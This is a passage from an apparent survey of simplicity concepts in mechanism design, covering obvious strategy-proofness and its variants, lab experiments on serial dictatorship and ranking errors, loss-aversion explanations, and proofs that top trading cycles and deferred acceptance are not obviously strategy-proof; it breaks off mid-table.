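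Pycia and Troyan (2023), in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, respond by limiting how far ahead the player plans. Each time she moves, she plans only for a certain set of her own decisions, called her planning horizon. Her move passes their test if the worst result of following her plan is at least as good as the best result of any other move. The worst result allows for anything that might happen outside the horizon, including her own later mistakes. When new decisions enter her horizon, she can make a new plan that contradicts the old one.

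The length of the horizon determines how demanding the test is:

- If she plans all her future moves, the test is the same as obvious dominance.
- If she plans only her current move and her next one, a move that passes is one-step dominant, and a mechanism in which everyone always has such a move is one-step simple.
- If she plans only her current move, a move that passes is strongly obviously dominant, and the mechanism is strongly obviously strategy-proof (SOSP).

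A move that passes the test with a short planning horizon also passes with a longer one. In chess, White's opening move passes only if White can plan very far ahead. When White can force checkmate in three moves, White needs to plan two moves beyond the current one. Pycia and Troyan suggest that experimenters could measure people's sophistication by the longest horizon at which they still play correctly.

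### Trusting one's next move

The difference between these concepts already appears in a game with one player and two moves, which Zhang uses:

| First move | Second move | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | Up | 10 |
| **Left** | Down | 0 |
| **Right** | Up | 0 |
| **Right** | Down | 5 |

"Left, then up" is obviously dominant because 10 is the highest payoff in the game. It is also one-step dominant, since the player only has to plan one move ahead. But if she can't count on herself to choose up, left might give her 0 and right might give her 5, so left is not strongly obviously dominant.

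A bidder in an ascending auction is in a similar position. Suppose the object is worth $10 to her and the price is $6. Neither staying nor leaving is strongly obviously dominant, because staying might lead to a loss if she gets carried away and wins at $12, and leaving gives up a possible gain of $4. She can see that staying is right by planning one step ahead. If she stays now and leaves at her next turn, she either wins at $6 or ends up with nothing, which is what she would get by leaving now. She can make the same plan again at $7 and at each later price, so she keeps postponing her exit until the price passes $10.

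Some games that are obviously strategy-proof (OSP) need far more foresight. Pycia and Troyan describe one in which two players share out 100 objects, taking turns to either take an object on offer or pass. If somebody first takes an object within their own first 50 turns, the other player can then take anything they were offered before. If it happens later, the other player can take any object that is left. Suppose player 1 likes object 100 best and object 1 second best, and her first offer is object 1. Passing is obviously dominant, because she can be sure of ending up with one of these two objects. But she may have to wait dozens of turns before either is on offer again. One-step simplicity requires that she can see the benefit of passing by looking only as far as her next turn, so it rules out this game.

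SOSP rules out much more. When people's preferences can vary widely enough, each person in an SOSP mechanism has at most one move that affects her own result. An organiser can therefore run any such mechanism by approaching people in turn and offering each a single menu, such as a list of goods with prices. Pycia and Troyan think this helps explain why posted prices are popular. They also cite experiments in which nearly everyone played SOSP mechanisms as theory predicts.

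This simplicity limits what an organiser can do. If there are at least two bidders, with values drawn independently from the same list of at least three possible values, no SOSP mechanism always sells an object to the bidder who values it most. In auctions for a single object, one-step simple mechanisms can implement every rule that OSP mechanisms can. In other settings, each shortening of the horizon can make some rules impossible to implement.

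### Sudoku and the search for an answer

A Sudoku solver fills a grid of 81 squares with the digits 1 to 9 so that no digit appears twice in any row, column or three-by-three box. Some squares are already filled, and we can assume the puzzle has only one solution. Suppose the solver fills in the squares in a fixed order and scores 1 for the solution and 0 for anything else.

If a Sudoku solver enters the right digit in a square, her worst result is 0, because she may go wrong later, and if she enters a wrong digit, her best result is 0. The right digit is therefore strongly obviously dominant at every step, even for someone who can't plan ahead. The game remains SOSP if she submits the whole grid at once. Zhang points out that filling the squares one by one doesn't seem to help the solver, because she learns nothing between moves. A dynamic version that passes the strictest of these tests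 may therefore be no easier than the static one.

A Sudoku solver has no opponent and no hidden information, so she has only one case to think about. She has to find the solution among the possible grids, and if 51 squares are empty, there are more than 10^48 ways to fill them. The concepts based on obvious dominance concern how easily someone can tell that a plan is best once she knows where each plan can lead. They leave out the work of finding the plan. Moshe Babaioff, Shahar Dobzinski and Ron Kupfer (2023) measure this kind of work by the number of operations needed to find the best item on a menu.

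Sudoku isn't a strategic game, but real mechanisms can contain the same difficulty, so a theory of strategic simplicity may still need to explain it. If a shop posts a price for every combination of 20 goods, a customer faces a single menu, as in Pycia and Troyan's SOSP mechanisms, but the menu has more than a million entries.

Whether this menu is hard depends on what the customer wants. If she values each good independently of the others, and the price of a combination is the sum of the individual prices, she can decide on one good at a time. But if she wants a pair of shoes and the shop sells each shoe separately, adding one shoe to an empty basket makes her worse off, although buying both may make her better off.

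Zhang's criterion of local improvement solvability captures this difference. It requires that repeated small improvements always lead to a dominant strategy. Sudoku fails it for the same reason as the shoes do. If two squares are wrong, correcting one still leaves a score of 0, so no change to a single square is an improvement.

Chess also fails if each step can change White's move in only one position. Suppose White's strategy includes a losing move now, after which Black could still err and lose, and a blunder in the line that follows the right move. Correcting only the current move leads White into the later blunder, which does worse than the original move against some opponents. Correcting only the later blunder changes nothing, because play never reaches it.

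This partly explains why these games are hard, but a game can fail the criterion and still be easy. The small game with payoffs of 10, 5 and 0 fails because a player who plans to go right and then down, and who would also choose down after going left, gets 5 and can't do better by changing only one decision. Yet anyone can solve the game by looking at its four payoffs.

Passing the criterion doesn't make a game easy, either. Suppose the Sudoku solver earned a point for every correct square and learned her score only at the end. Correcting any wrong square would then improve her score, so the puzzle would be local improvement solvable. But she would still have to work out which digits were correct, with no more clues than before. Zhang acknowledges that the criterion doesn't measure how hard each comparison is.

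### A game that is easy without being obvious

In the number-picking game, two players each pick a whole number from 0 to K. Each receives their own number plus λ times the other's, where λ is greater than K. Here are some of a player's payoffs when K is 10 and λ is 20:

| | The other picks 0 | The other picks 5 | The other picks 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She picks 9** | 9 | 109 | 209 |
| **She picks 10** | 10 | 110 | 210 |

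Raising her number by one always adds exactly one to her payoff, so she should pick K. This is also what the other player would like her to do. But picking K is not obviously dominant, as two lines show:

- If she picks K, her worst payoff is K, when the other picks 0.
- If she picks a smaller number a, her best payoff is a + λK, when the other picks K, and this is more than K.

A dynamic version solved this problem for the sealed-bid auction. We could try the same here by letting the players take turns openly raising their numbers by one. A player who stops cannot resume. This works if λ is 1. A player who stops at her first turn gets at most 0 + 10, and one who keeps going to 10 gets at least 10.

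If λ is 20, stopping at 0 could bring her 200, while going on guarantees only 10. The game is no longer even strategy-proof, because the other player might plan to stop at 0 if she raises her number and to go up to 10 if she stops. Against this plan, she gets 10 by going on and 200 by stopping.

Zhang proves that when λ is greater than K, the problem affects every dynamic version with the same outcomes. Losing one unit of the other player's number then lowers her payoff by more than she could ever gain by raising her own. If the other player can react to her choices, he can make the recommended strategy a mistake. A strategy-proof version therefore has to keep her choices from influencing his number, and she must choose without knowing which number he is going for. Her worst and best cases are then as far apart as in the static game, so no version is OSP.

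Whether an OSP version exists depends on λ, although the right choice and the reason for it stay the same. Zhang takes this as evidence that the formal classification doesn't measure how hard the decision is.

Zhang offers no experiment, however, so the claim that the game is easy rests on judgement. In voting experiments, many people missed choices that were just as safe. The game also looks easy because of its formula. The pattern would be harder to spot in a table of 121 cells, although the game would be the same. The limited player in Li's theory would know only that choosing 10 can lead to anything from 10 to 210 and choosing 9 to anything from 9 to 209, and might well hesitate.

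In other games too, showing people more can mean that their best strategy is no longer dominant. Nagel and Saitto (2025), in *As-If Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, find that a designer who wants dominant strategies often has to hide most of what participants could see of each other's earlier moves. Yet experiments and theory suggest that more transparency can make behaviour more predictable, even if it leaves people without dominant strategies.

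Their compromise is a mechanism in which each person has a strategy that would be dominant if the others behaved as though the mechanism were static. These strategies must also be best replies to one another, whatever people's preferences are. The turn-taking game with λ at 20 seems to qualify, because going up to 10 is best both against anyone who has settled on a number in advance and against someone else who goes up to 10.

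### Comparing cases and trusting oneself

Zhang arranges strategy-proofness, OSP and SOSP in a table with a new condition, action-proofness. The rows concern what a player must work out about things she can't see, and the columns concern her own later moves.

| | Later moves follow the recommended plan | Later moves could be anything |
|---|---|---|
| **Compare case by case** | Strategy-proof | Action-proof |
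| **Compare the worst result with the best** | OSP | SOSP |

A mechanism is action-proof if, at every decision on the recommended path, the recommended action does at least as well as any other in every case, whatever the player does at her other decisions. The comparison holds those other decisions fixed. She must think through the cases but doesn't need to trust her future self. The idea is close to Selten's agent normal form, in which a separate agent makes each of a player's decisions.

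The sealed-bid second-price auction is action-proof, because a bidder decides only once and has no later moves, but it isn't OSP. The live clock auction is OSP but not action-proof. If a bidder who values the item at $10 is going to stay in to the end, staying in at $6 can lead her to win at $12, and she would have done better to leave at $6.

A mechanism can also be both OSP and action-proof without being SOSP. In the following game, a player chooses between A and B, and then between C and D if she chose A. Her payoff also depends on a fact she can't see:

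| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A, then C** | 10 | 10 |
| **A, then D** | 9 | 1 |
| **B** | 8 | 0 |

She needs only one of two skills to see that A is right. If she trusts herself to choose C, she doesn't have to consider the cases, because 10 is more than 8. If she doesn't trust herself but can compare the cases one by one, she can see that even "A, then D" beats B in each case. If she can do neither, she can't tell that A is better, because A might give her 1 and B might give her 8.

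Zhang also relates action-proofness to local improvement. Suppose a player can change one decision at a time, and her dominant plans never choose differently at a decision they both reach. Small improvements then lead to a dominant plan from every starting point exactly when the recommended action also always does strictly better in at least one case. This is why a player with two mistakes in her plan can get stuck in the left-right game, where going left helps only if her second move is also correct.

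### Degrees of difficulty

Luyao Zhang and Levin propose comparing the worst and best results within groups of cases. This gives conditions ranging from strategy-proofness, when each case is its own group, to OSP, when all cases form one group.

This doesn't help with the number-picking game. If a player groups just two of the other player's neighbouring numbers, 4 and 5, picking 10 might give her 90 and picking 9 might give her 109. She has to treat all 11 numbers as separate cases before 10 looks safe, so by this standard the game is as hard as it could be.

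Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2024), in *Obvious Strategy-proofness with Respect to a Partition*, divide the players into groups. For each combination of strategies the others in her own group might play, a player compares worst and best results only over what outsiders might do. They reason that members of a group may be able to talk before the game and form a shared idea of what each will do. The condition is the same as strategy-proofness when everyone is in one group and the same as obvious strategy-proofness (OSP) when everyone is alone.

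For example, suppose three people choose between x and y by majority vote, and Ann, who votes first, prefers x. Either vote could still lead to either outcome, so neither is obviously dominant. Now suppose Ann is in a group with Bob, who votes at the same time, and Carol votes after seeing both votes.

- If Bob votes for x, Ann secures x by voting for it, and can't do better by voting for y.
- If Bob votes for y, Ann's vote for x leaves the decision to Carol, while a vote for y settles it for y.

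Ann can see in either case that she should vote for x. Bob can reason in the same way about Ann, and Carol knows how the others voted. With these groups, the vote meets the condition, although it is not OSP. This approach suits a pair of colleagues on a committee better than anonymous bidders, who have no natural groups.

These concepts still only sort mechanisms into those that pass and those that fail. Nagel and Saitto, in *A Measure of Complexity for Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, rank every strategy-proof mechanism by how much contingent reasoning it requires, so that a designer can weigh simplicity against other goals even when no OSP mechanism is available. In Zhang's simplified version, the calculation has three steps:

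1. Merge a player's consecutive decisions if she learns nothing in between that rules out a payoff she could get by playing correctly.
2. At each remaining decision, delete any action whose best payoff is no higher than the worst payoff of another action, and repeat until nothing more can go.
3. Count the actions left. The mechanism's complexity is the largest count for any player, any preferences and any decision.

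In Zhang's small sealed-bid auction with bids from $0 to $7, a bid of $0 can at best tie and win nothing, so it is eliminated. For a bidder with a value of $3.50, each of the other seven bids might win the object at a price of $0, so all seven remain and the auction scores 7. In the live clock version, she chooses only between staying and leaving. Both options remain while the price is below her value, because staying could bring a profit or, if she stays too long, a loss, so that auction scores 2.

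This difference seems reasonable, but the measure produces odd scores for the other games. Sudoku scores 1, the lowest possible, because every wrong grid is worth no more than the right one. The number-picking game with numbers up to 10 scores 11, the highest possible for a single choice among 11 options. The measure compares the best payoff of one action with the worst payoff of another, so the 20 points for each unit of the other player's number far outweigh the one-point differences that make the choice easy.

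Emiliano Catonini and Jingyi Xue (2026) come closer to how a bidder might reason. Zhang describes their condition, local dominance, which compares two actions at a single decision in two parts:

- In the cases where the recommended action ends the player's part in the game, its worst result must be at least as good as the other action's best.
- In all other cases, the player must be able to carry on after the recommended action as she would have done after the other one, and get the same outcome.

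Suppose bidders in an auction take turns, and a bidder who values the item at $10 can bid $6 or leave. If she bids and her rival gives up, she gains $4. If he bids again, she can leave at her next turn with nothing, the same as if she had left at once. Bidding is therefore right, and she doesn't have to work out how the rest of the auction will go. This is much the same argument as the one-step plan, and Pycia and Troyan describe earlier work by Catonini and Xue as a weakening of one-step simplicity.

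Local dominance does better than obvious dominance on the game with left and right. The game fails local dominance, as it should under a test that doesn't rely on a later choice, because going left and then up doesn't give the same payoff as going right and then up. A winning strategy in chess should generally fail for a similar reason, since White can't play one opening move and then continue as if it had been another. But what counts as continuing in the same way depends on how the game labels its stages and actions, so relabelling the moves can change the result. In static games, local dominance is the same as obvious dominance, so a Sudoku grid submitted in one go still passes and the number-picking game still fails.

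## Choosing prizes in turn and submitting a ranking

The formal measures give different results for chess, Sudoku and number-picking, but the dynamic mechanism economists call serial dictatorship is simple by all of them. People take turns choosing from whatever is left, and each keeps what she takes. An organiser can use it to hand out rooms, shifts or places on courses without charging money.

The rule also has a static version, in which everyone at the same time submits a ranking of all the prizes. A computer then goes through the people in order of priority and gives each person the prize she ranked highest among those left. If everyone ranks and picks according to her real preferences, the two versions produce the same outcome.

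Their payoff tables differ, however. With four prizes, A, B, C and D, the person who picks second sees one of four possible sets of three remaining prizes, so she has 81 possible plans. Only 12 of them match a ranking. The others are inconsistent. For example, she might plan to take A over B when C is gone, but B over A when D is gone. Nobody with fixed preferences has a reason to use such a plan.

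### Swapping the top two

Suppose the prizes are worth 75, 50, 25 and 0 cents. An honest list runs from 75 down to 0. A player who swaps the top two entries gets these results, depending on what is left when the computer reaches her:

| Prizes left at her turn | Honest list | Top two swapped |
|---|---|---|
| **Both 75 and 50** | 75 | 50 |
| **75 but not 50** | 75 | 75 |
| **50 but not 75** | 50 | 50 |
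| **Neither** | 25 or 0 | The same |

The swap is never better and is worse in the first row, but a player has to go through the rows to see this. Any of the 24 possible lists can lead to any of the four prizes, so comparing worst results with best results can't show that one list is better than another. As Li points out, someone who only compares possible results sees that the honest list might leave her with the third-best prize, while the swapped list might bring her the second-best. The swap can therefore look like a way to secure the 50 cents.

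A player who picks in turn knows which row she is in. If the 75 and the 50 are both still available, she can have either for certain, so she takes the 75. She has no later moves to plan, so the choice is even strongly obviously dominant.

In the ranking version, a player can reach the right answer in a few steps. Zhang treats two rankings as neighbours if swapping two adjacent prizes turns one into the other. Neighbouring rankings lead to different results only when everything above the two prizes is gone and both are still available, so the better prize should come first. A player can turn any list into the honest one through such swaps, each of which is an improvement, and with four prizes she needs at most six. But a screen that asks for a complete ranking doesn't prompt her to make these comparisons.

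### Li's two versions

Li tested both versions with groups of four, who played ten rounds. Everyone could see what the four prizes were worth, between nothing and $1.25. Each player also received a private priority score from 1 to 10, so she had a good idea of her place in the order but couldn't be sure of it. Eighteen groups played each version. The table shows how often the prizes did not go to the people who would have received them under dominant strategies:

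| | Rankings | Picking in turn |
|---|---|---|
| **All rounds** | 36% | 7% |
| **Rounds 1–5** | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| **Rounds 6–10** | 28.9% | 6.7% |

The improvement with practice in the ranking version is not statistically significant, but the gap between the versions is significant in both halves. Picking took only about 40 seconds per game.

Twenty-nine percent of the submitted lists contained an error. If errors were spread evenly, about three-quarters of the ranking games would have included at least one wrong list, and roughly half of those games would still have ended with the right allocation. Many errors are harmless. For example, if the others rank honestly, swapping the top two prizes matters only for the player who is first in the order. In the picking version, where the last player has no choice, a failure rate of 7 percent means that people chose wrongly about once in forty picks.

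The most common error, swapping the top two prizes, accounted for only 18 percent of the wrong lists. Complete reversals, with the worst prize first, were almost as common.

Some explanations that are plausible for auctions don't work well here. Every player knew what the prizes were worth to the others, and the group's total earnings were fixed. Low stakes don't explain the errors either. In the one-shot games that Li ran later, with prizes of up to $15, 33 percent of lists were wrong, and each wrong list cost the player $2.30 on average. Luyao Zhang and Levin found a similar rate, 37 percent, in their own ranking game.

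### Tentative picks and final picks

A player who picks in turn chooses one prize from a menu instead of ranking them all, and she knows that she will get what she chooses. Bó and Hakimov (2024), in *Pick-an-Object Mechanisms*, separated these two features by adding a version in which picks are tentative. Everyone first picks a prize from the full menu. The person with the highest priority keeps hers, and anyone else who picked it picks again from the rest. The person with the second-highest priority then keeps her current pick, and so on.

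In this version too, a person should always pick her favourite from the menu. But this isn't obvious, because she might lose her favourite to someone with higher priority and end up with something poor, whereas if she started with her second choice, she might keep it.

The experiment took place in Berlin with 296 students in groups of eight. A student's favourite object was worth €22 to her, her second choice €19, and so on down to €1. Students knew their own preferences and priority scores but not other students'.

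| | Lists | Tentative picks | Final picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Followed true preferences throughout** | 72% | 75% | 98% |
| **Average rank of the object received (1 is best)** | 2.49 | 2.35 | 2.37 |

Bó and Hakimov had conjectured that these mechanisms are easier because people choose from a menu. The results for serial dictatorship don't support this, since tentative picks were not significantly more truthful than lists. The large improvement came only when picks were final. Tentative picks did help with more complicated matching rules. The test of truthfulness was stricter for lists, which had to rank all eight objects in the right order, but counting only the entries down to the object received didn't change the pattern.

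Prizes did not improve as much as choices did. Both kinds of picking improved the average result by a little more than a tenth of a rank, or roughly 40 cents, and the difference between them is not significant. This is partly because when one person ends up with a worse prize, another often gets a better one. Tentative pickers also made many harmless mistakes, since someone with low priority who first picks the wrong object often loses it anyway and gets to choose again. When picks are final, every mistake leaves the picker with a worse prize, but there were very few.

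The students played serial dictatorship last, after 14 rounds of a more complicated rule. The final-pick group had practised on a version of that rule that was also obviously strategy-proof (OSP), which may have raised the group's rate of truthful choices. But a separate experiment by Hakimov, Dorothea Kübler and Siqi Pan, in which people played only the final-pick version, found a similar rate.

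### Misranking on purpose

Li interprets a wrong list as a failure to recognise the best one. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin (2022) argue in *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* that some people may understand the rules and still prefer a wrong list because they are loss averse relative to their expectations. Such a person compares the prize she gets with the ones she thought she might get, and falling short hurts her more than doing better pleases her. Since her list determines what she can hope for, she can avoid disappointment by aiming low.

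In the model that Dreyfuss and colleagues apply to Li's data, a list is worth

2 × (average prize) − (λ − 1) × (spread),

where λ measures how much more a loss hurts than an equal gain pleases. The average prize counts twice because the player also enjoys the news that she has a chance of winning something. To calculate the spread, we take each pair of prizes she might get, multiply their chances together and then by the difference in value, and add up the results.

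If everyone ranks honestly, a player with the lowest priority score, 1, has an 86 percent chance of getting nothing, a 13 percent chance of 25 cents and a 1 percent chance of 50 cents. Her average prize is 3.75 cents and the spread is about 3.3 cents. If λ is 2, the honest list is worth 4.2 cents to her. If λ is 4, it is worth −2.3 cents, and she would rather list the worthless prize first and be certain of getting nothing. An ordinary dislike of risk can't explain this choice, because the honest list never gives her less than the worthless prize does.

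With a middling score, a strongly loss-averse player does best to list the second prize first. With a high score, she should rank honestly, because she is likely to get the top prize. Meisner and von Wangenheim (2022), in *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms*, show how Li's participants ranked the prizes at each score. These are some of the figures:

| Priority score | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | All scores |
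|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest list** | 61% | 59% | 55% | 86% | 91% | 71% |
| **Top two swapped** | 1% | 4% | 12% | 7% | 1% | 5% |
| **Top three reversed** | 7% | 8% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| **All four reversed** | 18% | 4% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

The pattern is close to the prediction. Meisner and von Wangenheim prove which lists loss aversion can justify. Prizes better than the one listed first must appear in reverse order of preference, and worse ones in their true order. Only 8 of the 24 possible lists satisfy this condition, including the honest one, but 87.5 percent of the submitted lists did. More than half of the wrong lists fit the theory, compared with 30 percent if people had picked wrong lists at random. Some of the remaining wrong lists may fit too, because anyone who lists the worst prize first will get it if the other participants rank honestly, whatever the rest of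 her list.

The theory also explains why picking in turn works. A player who can see which prizes are left and take one doesn't risk disappointment, so she takes the best. Li's comparison of 36 and 7 percent therefore doesn't show whether people misunderstand the ranking version or avoid honest lists because they don't want to raise their hopes.

### Cheap mistakes

Low-priority players may also misrank prizes because they have less to lose. To allow for this, Dreyfuss and colleagues assume that people make random errors, and make them more often when they lose less by doing so. In a 2019 draft, they estimate the loss-aversion parameter λ at 2.0 and find that Li's data are more than ten million times more likely at this value than with no loss aversion. Their estimate from the one-shot games is 2.2.

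These estimates support loss aversion more strongly than deliberate misranking. In this model, nobody misranks on purpose unless λ is above 3. At a λ of 2, the honest list is still best at every score, and loss aversion only makes errors matter less. When the estimates allow for differences between people, the average λ is between 1.6 and 3.0 with a wide spread, so some people may be above 3.

Meisner and von Wangenheim's model leaves out the pleasure of learning that one has a chance, which lowers the threshold to 2. They cite a review of more than 150 articles in which 38 percent of the estimates of λ were above 2. By their reckoning, many people would misrank on purpose if their chances were poor enough. They still think loss aversion is only part of the explanation, because advice and training change what some people do.

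The best evidence that misranking isn't just carelessness comes from players with the lowest priority score. A player with this score is almost never first in the order, so swapping the top two prizes loses her almost nothing, but only 1 percent did it. Reversing the whole list gives up a 14 percent chance of winning something, and 18 percent did that. These players can't have been trying to improve their chance of getting the prize they listed first, because it was the worst one. But some may have assumed they would be last, concluded that their list didn't matter, and written down what they expected to get.

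People might also care about the ranking itself. Kloosterman and Troyan (2023) hypothesise that people value a prize more if they ranked it higher. Someone who expects to get the third prize would then enjoy it more if she had listed it first.

### Data that could separate the explanations

Dreyfuss and colleagues suggest making a good prize less likely but more valuable, so that its average value stays the same. Misranking it would still cost the same amount of money on average, so people who are merely careless about errors that cost little should misrank as often as before. Loss-averse people should misrank more often, because a small chance of a large prize creates more room for disappointment.

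A more direct test would be to show people the chances each list gives them of winning a prize. A player with a score of 1 would then choose between a list that is certain to win nothing and one with a 14 percent chance of a prize. If they still chose the first, misunderstanding the rules would be an unlikely explanation.

Meisner and von Wangenheim propose a test that uses a mechanism by Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski, in which the right choice is obvious but the result is uncertain. Two students, Ann and Bob, apply to two schools with one place each. Ann has priority at the first school and Bob at the second. Ann can take the place at the first school immediately, which leaves the second to Bob. Otherwise, Bob chooses either school and Ann gets the other.

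Suppose Ann prefers the second school but knows that Bob almost certainly wants it too. Letting Bob choose is obviously dominant, because at worst she gets the first school, which is also the best she can get by taking it now. If obvious dominance is all that matters, she should let him choose. But if she is sufficiently loss averse, she will take the first school to avoid getting her hopes up.

### Taking something for certain or passing

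Ann's choice is typical of OSP mechanisms that don't use money. Pycia and Troyan prove that any such mechanism can take the form of what they call a millipede game. On a player's turn, the mechanism offers her a set of results that she can take for certain, which ends her part in the game. It may also give her a single option to pass, in the hope of a better offer later.

The reason is roughly that if two of a player's options both made her result depend on other players' choices, then for some preferences either option might turn out better. She would have to think case by case to choose between them. So at most one option can leave the result open. Picking in turn is the simplest millipede game, because nobody ever passes.

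Passing on an object seems to be the hard part. Before testing serial dictatorship, Bó and Hakimov tested a more complicated rule in which some students already had first claim on an object. In the OSP version, these students could take such an object or turn it down and try for one that somebody else had first claim on. The right strategy was obviously dominant in both cases, but 93 percent of students followed it when it meant taking an object on offer and only 56 percent when it meant turning one down. The second figure is about the same as when students submitted lists.

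Bó and Hakimov conclude that people find it hard to look ahead. Loss aversion could produce the same pattern, because a student who turns down a guaranteed option risks disappointment. The two groups also faced different situations, since only one already had first claim on what they wanted.

Pycia and Troyan show that a millipede game is one-step simple exactly when a player who passes is sure that on her next turn she will have an offer at least as good as anything she has turned down.

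Their strongest concept, SOSP, leads to sequential choice, in which each person gets a single menu or price list. If a player can't rely on her own later choices, passing is risky because she might turn down every good offer that follows. One move therefore has to settle everything she can influence. If the menu has three or more options, she gets exactly what she chooses.

Menus with two options are an exception because the result may depend on what others do. Ann's choice meets even the strictest standard of simplicity, since she moves only once and can't do worse by letting Bob choose. A mechanism can therefore meet this standard and still give a loss-averse person a reason to turn down the right option. This can't happen with longer menus, because each person knows what she will get when she chooses.

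When people choose in turn, whoever goes first has an advantage, so organisers often draw the order at random. This is known as random priority. An earlier version of Pycia and Troyan's paper included a proof that random priority is the only OSP mechanism that treats everyone alike and never leaves people wanting to exchange prizes afterwards. They removed the proof to shorten the paper.

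## School and college admissions: when no tree makes the right choice obvious

Picking in turn works when everyone can stand in one queue. Schools and colleges often rank applicants differently, for example because one goes by maths grades and another by languages, so a student may be at the front of one queue and the back of another. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol apply to three schools with one place each, and the schools have these priorities:

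| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hill** | Ann | Bob | Carol |
| **Lake** | Bob | Carol | Ann |
| **Park** | Carol | Ann | Bob |

From best to worst, Ann's ranking is Lake, Hill, Park. Bob's is Hill, Lake, Park, and Carol's is Lake, Park, Hill.

### Deferred acceptance and top trading cycles

David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proposed deferred acceptance in 1962. Students submit rankings, and a computer sends each student's application to the first school on her list. Each school tentatively keeps the applicant with the highest priority and rejects the others, whose applications go to their next choices. The procedure ends when no school rejects anyone. Here it takes four steps:

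1. Ann and Carol apply to Lake, which keeps Carol. Bob applies to Hill.
2. Ann applies to Hill, which keeps her and rejects Bob.
3. Bob applies to Lake, which keeps him and rejects Carol.
4. Carol applies to Park and gets in.

Ann ends up at Hill, Bob at Lake and Carol at Park. This matching is stable, meaning no student and school would both prefer each other to what they got. Deferred acceptance always produces a stable matching, and no other stable matching is better for any student. Deferred acceptance is also strategy-proof for the students. Schools compare applicants only by priority, so a student doesn't hurt her chances at her second choice by trying her favourite first.

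Top trading cycles, which Shapley and Herbert Scarf published in 1974, lets students trade their priorities. Each student points to her favourite school, and each school points to the student with the highest priority there. Whenever the pointing forms a loop, every student in it gets the school she points to and leaves, and the others point again. In our example, Ann points to Lake, Lake to Bob, Bob to Hill and Hill to Ann, so Ann gets Lake and Bob gets Hill. Carol then gets Park.

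Ann and Bob prefer this to the result of deferred acceptance, and Carol is no worse off. But the matching isn't stable, because Carol would rather go to Lake, where she has priority over Ann. Organisers who must respect priorities therefore use deferred acceptance, while those who care only about students' preferences have a reason to use top trading cycles, which is also strategy-proof.

### Mistakes in real clearinghouses

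The clearinghouse for American medical graduates now uses deferred acceptance, with the applicants proposing. Its allowances for couples slightly weaken strategy-proofness, but in computational experiments, an applicant had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of gaining from a false list. The organisers tell applicants to rank jobs in their true order.

Some applicants submit untruthful lists. Li cites a survey by Alex Rees-Jones (2018) in which 17 percent of applicants said they had done so. Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek then ran an experiment with the same algorithm and real money. They recruited medical students who had just been through the process, and 23 percent of them submitted untruthful lists.

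We usually can't tell whether a real applicant's list is honest. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer (2021) found an exception in Israel, where applicants for graduate psychology degrees could rank the same programme with and without a scholarship. Some put the version without the scholarship first. Shorrer and Sándor Sóvágó (2023) found the same behaviour among applicants for undergraduate degrees in Hungary. The scholarships were worth thousands of euros, and a preference for one university over another can't explain the order. Some of these applicants may have wanted to avoid disappointment, as loss-averse people do when they rank prizes.

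Participants seem less likely to report their preferences truthfully when they have more schools to rank. In laboratory markets with three or four schools, 65 to 85 percent of participants eventually submit truthful lists. When Yan Chen and Onur Kesten compared market sizes, 75 percent of participants were truthful with four schools and 45 percent with six.

### Two proofs that no tree can help

Sequential play makes serial dictatorship obviously strategy-proof (OSP), but Li proved that no game tree does the same for top trading cycles when at least three people each start out owning one object. In our market, having the highest priority at a school works like owning it.

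Suppose there were such a tree. If we ruled out some of the students' possible preferences and cut off the branches that only those preferences lead to, the tree would still be OSP, because cutting branches can't make a plan's worst result worse or another plan's best result better. So we only need to find a small set of possible preferences for which no tree works. We'll assume that each student's least favorite school is the one where she has top priority, which leaves only her ranking of the other two unknown.

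Some student must be the first to face a real choice, in which she acts on one of her two possible rankings. The market looks the same from every student's position, so we can suppose she is Ann. Nobody has revealed anything yet. Ann prefers Lake to Park and Park to Hill.

- If she acts on this ranking, it may turn out that Bob wants Park and Carol wants Lake. They trade, and Ann is left with Hill, her last choice.
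- If she acts as though she preferred Park, it may turn out that Carol wants Hill. Ann and Carol trade, and Ann gets Park, her second choice.

In serial dictatorship, the person who chooses first can take what she wants, but whether Ann gets Lake depends on Bob. Her worst outcome from honesty can therefore be worse than her best outcome from lying, so honesty isn't obviously dominant.

Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2015) use the same method on stable matchings in *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof*. An OSP mechanism must be strategy-proof, and deferred acceptance with students applying is the only strategy-proof rule that always produces a stable matching. So they only need to show that no game tree makes deferred acceptance OSP. They again allow each student two rankings, and Ann is again the first to face a real choice. Her true ranking is Lake, Hill, Park.

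| | Ann acts on | Bob's ranking | Carol's ranking | Ann gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | Lake, Hill, Park | Park, Lake, Hill | Lake, Hill, Park | Hill |
| **Dishonest** | Park, Lake, Hill | Hill, Park, Lake | Hill, Park, Lake | Lake |

In the honest case, Ann and Carol both apply to Lake, which prefers Carol, so Ann goes to Hill. In the dishonest case, Bob and Carol both apply to Hill, which keeps Bob. Carol then applies to Park and displaces Ann, who ends up at Lake, her true favourite. Ann's worst result from honesty is again worse for her than her best result from dishonesty. The same argument applies to Bob and Carol with the names changed.

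The proof also applies to any larger market in which three of the schools have these priorities over three of the students. In a large market where schools rank students at random, this pattern almost certainly occurs, and no stable mechanism is OSP for more than two students unless students vastly outnumber schools.

### Priorities that leave a way out

Both proofs depend on how much the schools' rankings of students differ. If all the schools rank students in the same order, letting students pick in that order produces a stable matching, and the right choice is obvious.

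Ashlagi and Gonczarowski show that an OSP version also exists if the priorities are acyclical. Priorities are acyclical when we can sort the students into groups of one or two so that every school ranks everyone in earlier groups above everyone in later ones. Suppose Ann and Bob are the first group, and each school ranks one of them first and the other second. The organiser asks Ann whether her favourite is a school that ranks her first. If it is, she gets it. Otherwise, the organiser asks Bob the same question. If he also says no, each wants a school that ranks the other first, and both get their favourites. Ann risks nothing by saying no, because if Bob takes the school she wanted, she can still have any school she could have taken before.

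Thomas (2020), in *Classification of Priorities Such That Deferred Acceptance is Obviously Strategyproof*, determined exactly which other priorities work. Here is an example with six schools and six students, a to f:

| | Priority order |
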